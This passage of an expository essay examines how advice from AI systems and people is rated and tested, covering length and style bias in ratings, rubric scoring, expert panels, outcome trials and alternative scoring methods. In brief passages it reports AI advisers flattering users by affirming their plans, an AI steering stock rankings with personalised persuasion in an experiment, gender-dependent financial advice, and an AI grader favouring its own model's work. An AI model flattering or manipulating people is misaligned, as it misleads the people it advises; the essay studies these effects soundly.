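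The AI answers were also longer. Across the 25 posts that the researchers reused in a follow-up, the top Reddit comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's answers averaged 191. A language model then produced two edited versions of each, one by finding and filling gaps itself and the other by making changes that the first panel had suggested. Kumar and colleagues told it to keep the original voice and make only small edits, but it expanded the Reddit comments to an average of 317 words when it worked alone, compared with 120 when it followed the panel's suggestions.

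Forty-nine new raters with the same kinds of jobs then ranked the four edited versions. For overall effectiveness, they ranked the 317-word Reddit comments first and the 120-word ones last. The raters may have preferred length, but the model had also added content to the long comments, so the study can't separate the effects of length and content. For long-term benefit, the raters ranked both versions of GPT-4o's answers above the long Reddit comments, and the short Reddit comments were still last.

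The poor result for the short comments casts some doubt on improving advice by asking a panel what is wrong with it. The model made the changes that the first panel of advice-givers asked for, and other advice-givers liked the result least. The first panel's suggestions may not be at fault, though, because the model had to keep those comments near their original length, which left little room for improvement.

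### Professionals comparing work

GDPval tasks require finished work, such as a one-page plan showing venues where to put a touring band's amplifiers and microphones. The tasks cover 44 occupations, and a professional from the relevant occupation ranks the unlabelled results. In the first tests, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human professionals. In updated results, the top model won or tied roughly 74%.

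Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the most current ranking, uses the same tasks but replaces the professionals with a panel of AI judges. The panel's blind comparisons determine each model's Elo score. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each score has a margin of error of 25 to 27 points, so the order of these three means little.

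AI judges are an imperfect substitute for professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader that agreed with professionals 66% of the time. It did worse when grading work by capable OpenAI models, perhaps because it was itself an OpenAI model and favoured answers like its own. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three AI judges from different companies agreed with one another on 72–77% of GDPval comparisons. That figure counts only exact matches, so AI judges may agree with each other more than professionals do. Their agreement could come from a shared preference that professionals lack.

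A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losing work was. When OpenAI asked other professionals to review comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they most often rated the model's work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the professionals judged that the model's work had been better after all. Someone choosing an adviser would care much more about the 3% than about most of the other losses, but the ranking counts them all equally.

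### Points for every consideration

HealthBench, another OpenAI test, scores replies with rubrics instead of comparing them. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries took part, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Physicians wrote the criteria for judging each reply. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative number of points and that a reply either meets it or doesn't.

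An AI model, GPT-4.1, marks the replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the model agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. Doctors who wrote replies without help scored lowest. They could improve the replies of models from September 2024 by editing them, but by April 2025 the unedited replies of OpenAI's newer models were outscoring the doctors'.

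Doctors do surprisingly badly on criteria that doctors wrote. The models may give better answers, but rubrics also favour replies that mention more, and a doctor typing a reply is likely to stop after the important part. If someone writes that their father has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes, a nine-paragraph reply that first mentions an ambulance in the sixth paragraph could score higher than one that says only "Call an ambulance now."

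| Criterion | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells them to call an ambulance | +7 | 7 | 7 |
| Mentions other possible causes | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lists further warning signs | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Says what to tell the paramedics | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Advises waiting for the pain to pass | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the possible 15 points | | 47% | 100% |

Most people would rather have the short reply in that situation. The physicians could fix this rubric by requiring replies to mention the ambulance first, but they would have to foresee the problem.

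Both OpenAI and Artificial Analysis now adjust HealthBench scores for length, so padding a reply raises its score less. But the adjustment can't detect that a reply mentioned the ambulance too late, and it may penalise an extra paragraph that the patient needed. In a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis gives no credit to a document that contains a material fabrication, however many criteria it meets. A similar rule would suit medicine. In the chest-pain case, a reply that advised waiting could score zero overall instead of losing eight points.

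OpenAI has also published HealthBench Professional, a harder version with 525 conversations. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported length-adjusted scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5, 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI later revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the evaluation, so the 63.4% may not be exact. OpenAI designed this test, ran it on its rivals' models and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers. Given the GDPval grader's trouble with OpenAI's own models, a lead of two or three points is weak evidence that one model gives better medical advice than another.

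### Do experts see past style?

The cleanest test would be to show professionals and lay people the same advice in plain and polished versions. None of these studies did all of that, but several did part of it.

Kapadia and colleagues wrote financial advice in three styles, using the same facts, numbers, recommendation and core reasoning. One version was neutral and analytical, like a chatbot's, another was structured around principles, like a financial planner's, and the third was informal and drew on experience, like a forum comment. Even without labels, lay raters preferred the planner's style to the chatbot's on eight of ten measures. They thought it fitted the person's situation better (by 0.60 standard deviations) and was less likely to mislead or cause financial harm. Some of these ratings may be fair, since a clearer explanation of the same facts can mislead fewer people. But raters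 who thought one version suited the person better were responding to presentation, because both versions recommended the same thing.

On Reddit, AI answers beat human comments, but here an AI style lost to an expert's style when the content was equal. So an AI answer's win over a forum comment doesn't show that people prefer how AI writes. The AI answer may have had better content, or the forum comment may have been weak.

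The best evidence on professionals is indirect. Claude Opus 4.1 came first in GDPval and stood out for layout and appearance, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy and lost mainly through formatting errors. GPT-5 came first on plain-text tasks, where there is much less to format. The plain-text tasks also came from different occupations, so appearance doesn't fully explain the reversal. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to inspect its files as images, fix the layout, avoid excess words and check its work for errors, its win rate rose by about five percentage points. Some of that gain may come from fewer mistakes, but the instructions were mostly about formatting.

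The professionals may have been right to care about layout. A client will see a stage plan with overlapping labels as bad work, and OpenAI wanted graders to consider style as well as correctness. But even when a panel has good reasons to reward layout, its ratings will still mislead someone who wants to know whose judgment to trust. Outside AI, the examiners who gave higher marks to neat copies of the same scripts had no such reason to reward appearance.

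Spangher and colleagues found that stated criteria explained expert editors' choices better than they explained ordinary readers' ratings, so experts can apparently give better reasons for what they like. But a stated criterion can concern style, so this doesn't show that experts disregard style.

Organisers could ask about substance and appearance separately. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of longer business projects, AI judges compare the depth of the analysis in one vote and its presentation in another, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The headline score then combines the two votes. Separate questions probably help, but raters in the financial study answered ten separate questions, and style still influenced most of their answers.

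### When the whole panel is wrong

Experts learn from the same teachers and textbooks, so they can share errors that agreement between them doesn't reveal. In 1800, a panel of eminent European physicians would probably have marked down an adviser who refused to bleed a patient with a fever, and the panel's kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, might have been high.

Agreement between raters is better evidence of accuracy if they make their mistakes independently. Suppose one of two pieces of work is better, and two professionals are equally good at spotting it and err independently. If each is right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree 71% of the time and do better than guessing, each is right about 82% of the time. A majority of three such graders, the number OpenAI used for each result, would be right about 92% of the time. But if all three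 always choose the more attractive document, they will agree every time and kappa will be high, even though they are right only as often as the more attractive document is the better one.

Non-experts would often do no better than experts. Most patients in 1800, for example, also believed in bleeding. A better remedy is to add people whose mistakes are likely to differ from a doctor's, such as a nurse, a pharmacist and someone who has lived with the disease. The Berlin group did something similar when it compared psychologists with people whom non-psychologists had nominated as wise. HealthBench's use of doctors from 60 countries should reduce the influence of national habits, but not of habits shared across medicine.

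The objection is most serious for professions that rarely find out how their advice turned out. A surgeon soon learns that a wound has become infected, but a career coach may never hear whether a client was glad, ten years later, to have left teaching. Tetlock's political specialists had credentials and experience, yet their forecasts barely beat chance. A panel of coaches might therefore be very good at recognising what coaches normally say without being good at recognising which advice helps clients.

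Low agreement isn't always a fault either. Two experienced head teachers may disagree about the village school because one cares more about small classes and the other about the budget. Training them with a common manual would make them agree more often by teaching one of them to ignore something that matters.

### Who is an expert on right and wrong?

Moral advice can't be checked against an outcome like a patient's recovery, so people disagree about who the moral experts are, or whether there are any. In 2025, Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to rate advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

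The raters were members of the public, so the study measured how expert the advice seemed to them. They had not written the letters, so flattery should have swayed them less than it sways voters in an arena. But if their verdict decides who the better moral adviser is, moral expertise becomes a kind of popularity. Professional philosophers could decide instead, but then the columnist's own colleagues would set the standard.

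An organiser might choose philosophers because they are trained to notice contradictions, know the standard objections to familiar arguments and have spent longer on those arguments than most people. But philosophers who know all the same arguments still disagree about basic principles. Suppose a woman asks whether to tell her brother that his wife had an affair ten years ago. Philosophers who judge actions by their consequences might favour an adviser who recommends silence, while those who put honesty first might favour one who says she should tell him, so the organiser's choice of panel would decide the winner.

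Aristotle would object to both panels because he thought practical wisdom takes experience and good character, which a doctorate doesn't supply. He might prefer older people who have lived well, but to pick them the organiser would need to know what living well consists of, which is part of what the panel was supposed to judge.

Philosophers who disagree about the answer can still agree that some advice is careless. Both groups would probably mark down an adviser who didn't ask whether the brother had ever said he would want to know, or who forgot that the couple had children. A panel on moral questions is therefore more reliable for rejecting careless advice than for ranking thoughtful advice. Organisers could also publish how the panel split and its members' reasons, so that readers could see whether an adviser lost because of a careless omission or because most of the panel happened to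 put honesty first.

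## What happens to people who follow highly rated advice

The raters who compared Reddit's advice on self-discipline with GPT-4o's had to guess how much someone would gain from following each answer for several months. A trial can check such guesses by giving people advice and measuring what they do with it and how they fare. Researchers have run only a few such trials, but the results suggest that people can like and follow advice without ending up better off.

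### Following an AI's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In July 2025, 2,302 people, broadly representative of the British population, each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine randomly assigned groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about hobbies or interests.

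Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done what the model suggested. Whether people followed a suggestion did not clearly depend on how consequential or hard to reverse it was.

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had chatted about hobbies. By the follow-up, the two groups had nearly the same score, differing by 0.02 (95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher).

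People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, and they were more likely to say it had made them feel better. But the same was true in the hobby group, where the advice might have been about something as minor as which board game to try next. Perhaps people who are ready to change something both follow advice and feel better, whatever the advice is. Without the hobby group, the researchers might well have concluded that the advice worked.

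The participants' ratings did little to predict their behaviour either. People were more likely to follow the advice if they said after the conversation that they intended to, or if they found it surprising. Once the researchers had allowed for intention and surprise, ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not help predict whether people followed it.

These results don't show that GPT-4o's advice was bad. The trial had no group that talked to a friend or to nobody, and 20 minutes is little time to affect a measure that includes sleep and job satisfaction. Well-being after three weeks can also be the wrong test. Someone who follows good advice to have a lump examined may be far more anxious three weeks later. The trial also relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said they had because that seemed the expected answer.

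### Better ratings without more influence

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings with behaviour more directly. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much they would donate to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another participant, or nobody. Of the 572 participants, about 420 made the decision and the rest served as human advisers.

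People rated the AI advisers 0.98 standard deviations more rational and 0.92 more trustworthy than the human ones, and rated their advice 0.89 higher in quality. If ratings follow a normal distribution, a gap of 0.9 standard deviations means that a randomly chosen AI adviser would outscore a randomly chosen human about 74% of the time. In an arena, that win rate would put the AI about 180 points ahead.

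Yet donations hardly differed, averaging £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 with no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. The results are compatible with AI advice doing anything from lowering the average donation by about £10 to raising it by about £1, compared with no advice, so talking to the AI may have made people somewhat less generous.

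Donations were similar partly because the AI and human advisers gave similar recommendations. When they named an amount, the AI suggested £36.7 on average and the humans £35.9. The AI's higher ratings must therefore have come mostly from how it advised. It wrote 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the humans, and was more likely to share facts and give reasons. It also affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans, and people tend to give higher ratings to advisers who agree with them.

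The experiment shows a gap between ratings and influence, but it doesn't show that anyone received bad advice, because a decision about donating has no right answer. People would disagree about which group decided best depending on whether they think lottery winners should keep their money or give it away.

Advice can also influence people more without earning higher ratings. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three similarly promising pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for an order the researchers had chosen beforehand. When it framed its arguments around the person's own circumstances and values, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. But people did not rate this version detectably higher on any of seven measures, including trust and the quality of its answers.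 The two versions would have tied in a contest based on ratings, although one influenced people's decisions considerably more.

People's preferences also depend on what they want the adviser for. In Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people read three AI advisers' replies to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation. When asked whom they would consult, people most often (40% of the time) chose the adviser that reasoned from the values they cared about most but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. When they imagined using the advisers for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards one that matched both their values and the decision. The share who wanted none of the three rose from 12% when choosing whom to consult to 38% when choosing an adviser to act on their behalf.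 So winning a vote on whom to consult is weak evidence that people would trust the winner with the decision.

### More advice, same results

The AI's answer may have impressed people partly because it was long, at 525 words. In experiments that measured whether advice helped, *Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) found that people mistake more advice for better advice.

Most of their experiments used Word Scramble, in which players have 60 seconds to find words on a board of letters. One hundred people played six rounds and wrote advice for future players. Of another 2,085 people, some played one round, read the advice of a randomly chosen adviser, and played five more, while the others played without advice. Players who had advice from the best performers thought it had helped them more, even though they knew nothing about who had written it, but it did not raise their scores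 more than other advisers' advice did. A similar experiment with darts had similar results.

To find out why the top performers' advice seemed better, the researchers had two assistants code it for seven properties, such as how authoritative, articulate and actionable it was. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don’t Always Give Better Advice* reports that only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice, and that this number did not predict how much they improved.

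Word Scramble is convenient to test because everyone gets a score within minutes, but it is very different from deciding whether to emigrate. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, notes that players with more time might have absorbed more of the suggestions and benefited from them later. The advice was also about how to do a task rather than which option to choose, and a billionaire who can't teach anyone to invest may still know which shares to buy. The experiments do show that people who have just tried some advice can be wrong about whether it helped. Arena's voters choose before trying anything, so they have even less evidence, and rubrics that give points for every extra consideration may be biased in the same way as the players' ratings.

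### One adviser, two kinds of client

Suggestions that a player ignores do little harm, but in business it matters which ones the client picks. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave about half of 640 Kenyan small-business owners access to a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, which answered questions with three to five practical suggestions on topics such as motivating employees or raising healthy chickens. The others received a standard business guide. All the owners then reported their revenue and profits four times over two months.

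On average, the assistant had no detectable effect, with an estimated gain of 0.05 standard deviations (95% interval: -0.06 to 0.16). But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median did nearly 10% worse with the assistant than without it, while those above the median did about 15% better. The evidence for the harm (p = 0.007) is stronger than for the benefit (p = 0.07).

The researchers have changed their explanation. Their 2024 draft suggested that struggling owners had asked about harder problems, such as a beauty shop that had lost its customers. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, concludes that neither the two groups' questions nor the advice they got explains the difference, and attributes it to which suggestions the owners acted on. For example, cutting prices can reduce profits, while adding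 a well-chosen product can raise them. A summary for managers, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), says that the weaker owners lacked the judgment to filter out generic or misleading advice. This explanation is plausible but less secure than the effects themselves, because the experiment randomised access to the assistant and not the choice of suggestions.

Otis and colleagues also asked the owners how easily they could get business advice and how good it was. Access to the assistant did not clearly change the answers of either the weaker or the stronger owners, so the ratings gave no warning of harm. However, the questions covered advice from every source, so they did not precisely measure how the owners rated the assistant.

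If the published explanation is right, the quality of advice depends partly on who receives it. An expert panel might admire a list of one excellent idea and four mediocre ones, because experts can pick out the excellent one. A struggling shopkeeper may not be able to, and may need an adviser who makes a single sound suggestion, even though that adviser could easily lose a contest judged by the panel.

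### Simulating a lifetime of advice

Many financial decisions take decades to play out. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, avoided the wait by simulating what would happen to people who followed an AI's advice all their lives. They first asked about 1,000 American adults to write down how they would ask an AI for help with spending and investing. Each simulated person then starts work at 22 with no savings and goes through the same steps every year:

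1. The program draws a question written by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in it with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 answers the question.
3. A second model converts the answer into dollar amounts for spending, saving and each type of investment.
4. The program draws that year's pay, job changes and market returns at random, and the person moves on to the next year.

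For comparison, an economic model calculates which choices would give the person the most satisfaction from lifetime spending, given assumptions about how much people dislike risk and waiting.

Following the advice would bring most respondents closer to the economic model than their current behaviour does. A third of the respondents owned no shares, while over 99% of people following the advice would invest in the stock market. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but nearly everyone who followed the advice would have a sizeable buffer by age 30.

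The advice did worse on finer points. It relied on round numbers, and about 30% of the saving rates it recommended were multiples of 10%. Simulated people who followed it cut their spending by about half when they lost their jobs, even if they had plenty of savings. In the economic model, people drew on their savings and their spending hardly fell. A more detailed prompt, which listed the person's finances and asked for professional advice, reduced both problems.

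Questions written by women led to about 4% less wealth at age 60 than questions written by men, mainly because the AI recommended holding fewer shares. The researchers added gender labels at random and found that two-thirds of the difference in investment advice came from what men and women asked. The other third came from GPT-5.2 answering the same question differently depending on the stated gender.

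This method can compare two advisers under identical luck, which is impossible in real life. But the economic model requires an assumption about what people want. The model could match GPT-5.2's advice to save so much only if people valued spending next year 4.4% more than spending now. By the model's standard, the advice is too thrifty. A mother who wants to leave her children a house might think it right, though almost nobody in the survey mentioned an inheritance.

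Nobody rated the advice in the simulation, so it can't show whether the answers people like best are the ones that would leave them richest. The simulation also assumes that people do what the AI recommends every year. Real clients would probably follow some recommendations and ignore others, as the Kenyan owners did.

### Why outcomes rarely rank advisers

It might seem better to forget about ratings and rank advisers by how their clients fare. Suppose each decision counts as a success or a failure, and one adviser's clients succeed 55% of the time while another's succeed 50% of the time. An organiser wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference between equally good advisers. The number of independent decisions needed for each adviser is

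n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a small difference requires a very large sample.

| Success rates | Decisions needed per adviser |
|---|---|
| 52% and 50% | about 9,800 |
| 55% and 50% | about 1,560 |
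| 60% and 50% | about 380 |
| 70% and 50% | about 90 |

A careers adviser who saw one new client every working day would need more than six years to see 1,560 clients. Ranking ten advisers involves 45 pairwise comparisons, and the simplest correction for that many tests raises the number to about 3,350 clients per adviser. Levari and colleagues had at most about 21 players per adviser, which was enough to compare the top performers with the rest but far too few to tell which individual gave the best advice.

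Comparing advisers by business profits also requires large samples. In the Kenyan control group, monthly profits had a standard deviation slightly larger than their average. With a single survey and no data on earlier profits, an organiser would need about 1,850 businesses per adviser to detect a 10% difference in profit.

Outcomes are more useful for identifying a terrible adviser. If one adviser's clients succeed 50% of the time and another's succeed 30% of the time, about 90 decisions per adviser will usually be enough to show the difference.

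An AI system can easily advise 1,560 people in a day, but their outcomes may not be independent. If it tells them all to buy a house this spring and prices then fall, they will all do badly, and the organiser will have learned about only one bet on the housing market.

The clients also have to be comparable. Suppose the Kenyan estimates are exactly right, so that the assistant raises a strong business's profits by 15% and lowers a weak one's by 10%. With 80% strong clients, it would raise profits by 10% on average. With 20% strong clients, the same advice would lower them by 5%. Assigning clients at random solves this problem, but outside an experiment people choose their own advisers, and the hardest cases may go to the advisers with the best reputations.

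A tournament organiser sees only what happened after the option each client took. Someone who leaves teaching on an adviser's recommendation and is content ten years later might have been happier staying and becoming a head teacher. A randomised trial can estimate how a similar group would have fared with different advice, but it can't show whether a particular client chose well. People also tend to judge a decision by its result once they know how it turned out.

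Finally, the important results often arrive too late to use. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4 in 2023, and by March 2026 Choukhmane and colleagues were already studying GPT-5.2. If a ranking were based on whether people were glad, ten years later, that they had changed careers, most of the models in it would no longer be in use.

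## Scoring judgment when no answer key exists

Organisers who can't wait ten years for an outcome have to score answers against something else. They can use what people expect one another to say, what a second group of careful forecasters says, or what the other competitors think. They can also run a decision market, which still needs an outcome, but only for the option that somebody took.

### The surprisingly popular answer

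Suppose 65% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and 35% say it isn't. A majority vote gets this wrong, because the capital is Harrisburg. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed also asking people what share of the others will say yes, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. If the average prediction is 75%, people expect 25% to say no, but 35% do, so the method correctly chooses "no".

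The method works here because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital usually also know that others will guess Philadelphia, which is bigger and more famous. People who guess Philadelphia have less reason to expect disagreement.

More formally, suppose everyone knows that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% would if it weren't. Someone who is unsure will predict a figure in between. If people on average give Philadelphia a 40% chance of being the capital, their average prediction will be

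0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 65% = 75%

As long as respondents give Philadelphia any chance of being the capital, they will predict a "yes" vote above the true 65%, and "no" will win. The argument assumes that people know roughly how others would vote if an answer were true and if it were false, and that an answer gets more votes when it is true.

The method fails when people misjudge how common an opinion is. If 5% of people believe the moon landings were faked, but people predict on average that 3% do, the surprisingly popular answer is that they were faked.

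Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) tested a version for rankings in *SP-Rank*. They asked 1,152 online workers to judge countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price, four or five items at a time. Most participants also predicted how others would answer. An ordering scores well if it gets many votes and its supporters predict the rival orderings more often than the rivals' supporters predict it. A standard voting rule then combines the winning orderings of the small sets into one long ranking.

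The predictions helped a great deal. When people ordered four items and predicted the most common ordering, the Borda count put about 57% of pairs in the right order using votes alone and about 82% using the predictions as well. Guessing would give 50%. In the best case, the method put about 96% of pairs in a ranking of 36 items in the right order, compared with 70% for votes alone. Hosseini and colleagues call the gains consistent, but one voting rule did slightly worse with the predictions when people gave only their top choice and predicted only the most common top choice.

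All these questions had answers, even the one about paintings, which concerned price rather than merit. In an arena, the method would mean asking voters which reply they prefer and what percentage of voters will prefer each one. Suppose 60% vote for a flattering reply, but the average prediction was 70%. The critical reply then wins because it got 40% of the vote instead of the predicted 30%. That is a good result if the 40% recognised the flattery and knew that most people wouldn't. But if the question is whether to give up a well-paid job for more free time, the 40% may just be people who value free time more than others realised, and the method would reward their taste because it was underestimated.

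Voters who know the rule can also exploit it. Suppose 40 of 100 voters prefer adviser B, and everyone expects that. If ten of B's supporters claim to expect no votes for B, the average prediction falls to 36%, and B becomes surprisingly popular. Paying people for accurate predictions would discourage this, unless they care more about B winning than about the money.

### Predicting another careful group

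In reciprocal scoring, an organiser recruits forecasters with good records and randomly divides them into two teams that don't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer they come to the other team's median forecast. If that median is 40%, a forecaster who said 30% has a squared error of 0.01 and one who said 70% has 0.09. The organiser can calculate these scores immediately, even if the event is a century away.

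The hope is that people can best predict the answers of careful people by being careful themselves. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, find a figure of 100 million in a quick search, or arrive at 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. If all three say 500 million, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone, but the same is true if all three say zero. Agreeing on a lazy answer no longer works if everyone knows that one of the three, Anna, always does the work, and everyone expects that anyone who works hard will reach the same answer.

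Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model, in which a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize reports

(α × own estimate of the truth + π × expected average of the others' forecasts) / (α + π)

Here α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth and π is the size of the prize. The model assumes that everyone's evidence is noisy but unbiased, so the two estimates are the same and the forecaster reports honestly. If the others share a mistake, the estimates differ. Suppose a forecaster is confident that the answer is 500 million but knows that the others usually say 300 million. If α and π are equal, the forecaster reports 400 million, and a larger prize moves the report closer to 300 million.

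Karger and colleagues' main defence against this is to recruit people whose records show little bias. They also recommend large teams, because a forecaster may otherwise ignore evidence that the other team is unlikely to find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will. Friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance, so organisers should keep membership secret or use more than two teams.

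In the first test, 1,284 people answered ten questions about the end of June 2021, on subjects such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. One group competed for prizes based on the outcomes. A second competed under reciprocal scoring, with prizes based on how close their answers were to those of a panel of superforecasters. A third group's prizes went to people drawn at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate when judged by the outcomes (p = 0.40), and both beat the third. The reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the outcome group on a second measure, which also covered how uncertain people said they were (p = 0.03).

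This shows that people will work about as hard to predict what an expert panel will say as to predict real events. It is weaker evidence about distant or hypothetical events, because nobody has a track record of predicting the next century, as superforecasters do for oil prices a few weeks ahead.

The second test was closer to the intended use. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under each of 13 policies if the government introduced it immediately. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020. Together they expected a package of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, preventing more than 40,000 deaths that year.

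Nobody can check that figure, but the forecasters also predicted how many people would actually die. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the true number was just under 379,000, which was within the range they had considered plausible. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. The forecasters' agreement about policies did not mean that they understood the epidemic well. Both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news reports.

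Twelve of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though on average the difference was small.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed using reciprocal scoring for threats to humanity's survival. They warn that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions", so they wanted to combine it with a score that rewards explanations for improving readers' forecasts, measured against actual outcomes. If an explanation moves a reader's forecast from 40% to 60% and the event happens, the reader's Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.16, and the explanation earns 0.20 points. If the event doesn't happen, the explanation loses 0.20 points, a penalty that competitive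 debating doesn't have.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried these ideas from June to October 2022. Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts forecast dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and predicted one another's forecasts. The organisers rewarded accuracy and explanations that made other people more accurate. The two groups exchanged millions of words but did not converge. People who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were. Reciprocal scoring penalises that error, but the error is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

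One possible explanation for the deadlock is that people look for evidence confirming their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. But participants may also have had good reasons not to change their minds, since a stranger's argument about the year 2100 is hard to verify.

Later outcomes did not settle whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall. If one group had been much more accurate, that would have been some reason to prefer its long-range forecasts, although skill at predicting AI test scores or renewable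 energy may not extend to predicting extinction.

### Votes weighted by standing

Competitors can also judge one another. If all votes count equally, a poor adviser has as much influence as a good one, so an organiser can instead weight each vote by the voter's own score. Because the scores also depend on the votes, a computer can start with equal weights, calculate everyone's score, use those scores as the new weights, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. Search engines have used the same idea to rank web pages by the links they receive from other highly ranked pages.

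Suppose four advisers each divide their approval among the other three.

| Judge | Adviser A | Adviser B | Adviser C | Adviser D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| B | 20% | – | 60% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 20% | – | 20% |
| D | 10% | 80% | 10% | – |
| **Score with equal votes** | 22.5% | 30.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| **Score with weighted votes** | 26.0% | 25.0% | 32.3% | 16.7% |

When all votes count equally, B comes second, mostly because of D's support. The others rate D poorly, so weighting reduces D's influence and A overtakes B.

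*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted votes to rank language models on qualities such as kindness. A judge model compares two answers against a list of criteria without knowing which models wrote them, and the models that answer don't see the criteria. The weighting assumes that models that do better on the criteria are also better at judging them. This resembles the sceptical argument that it takes good judgment to recognise good judgment. Chang and colleagues think the assumption probably holds for kindness but may not for plain speaking.

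They also tested the method on 448 difficult science questions with known answers. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the key, and their ranking put only 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order. This is impressive but weak evidence that weighting the votes helps. The highest-scoring model's vote counted only about 1.6 times as much as the lowest's, so most of the success probably came from combining 15 opinions. The result also may not carry over to questions of judgment, because models that know the right answer to a science question will agree with one another, whereas good advisers may disagree about whether someone should emigrate.

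For kindness, Chang and colleagues compared the AI judges with seven people, including some of the researchers. They report that, on a scale from 0 to 2, people's scores differed from one another's by 0.313 on average, almost exactly as much as they differed from the AI judges'. However, the average difference between people includes each person's difference from themselves, which is always zero. Without those zeros, the average rises to about 0.37, so the people agreed with the AI judges slightly more than with one another. This may only mean that the human scores were noisy, since each person judged about 50 scenarios.

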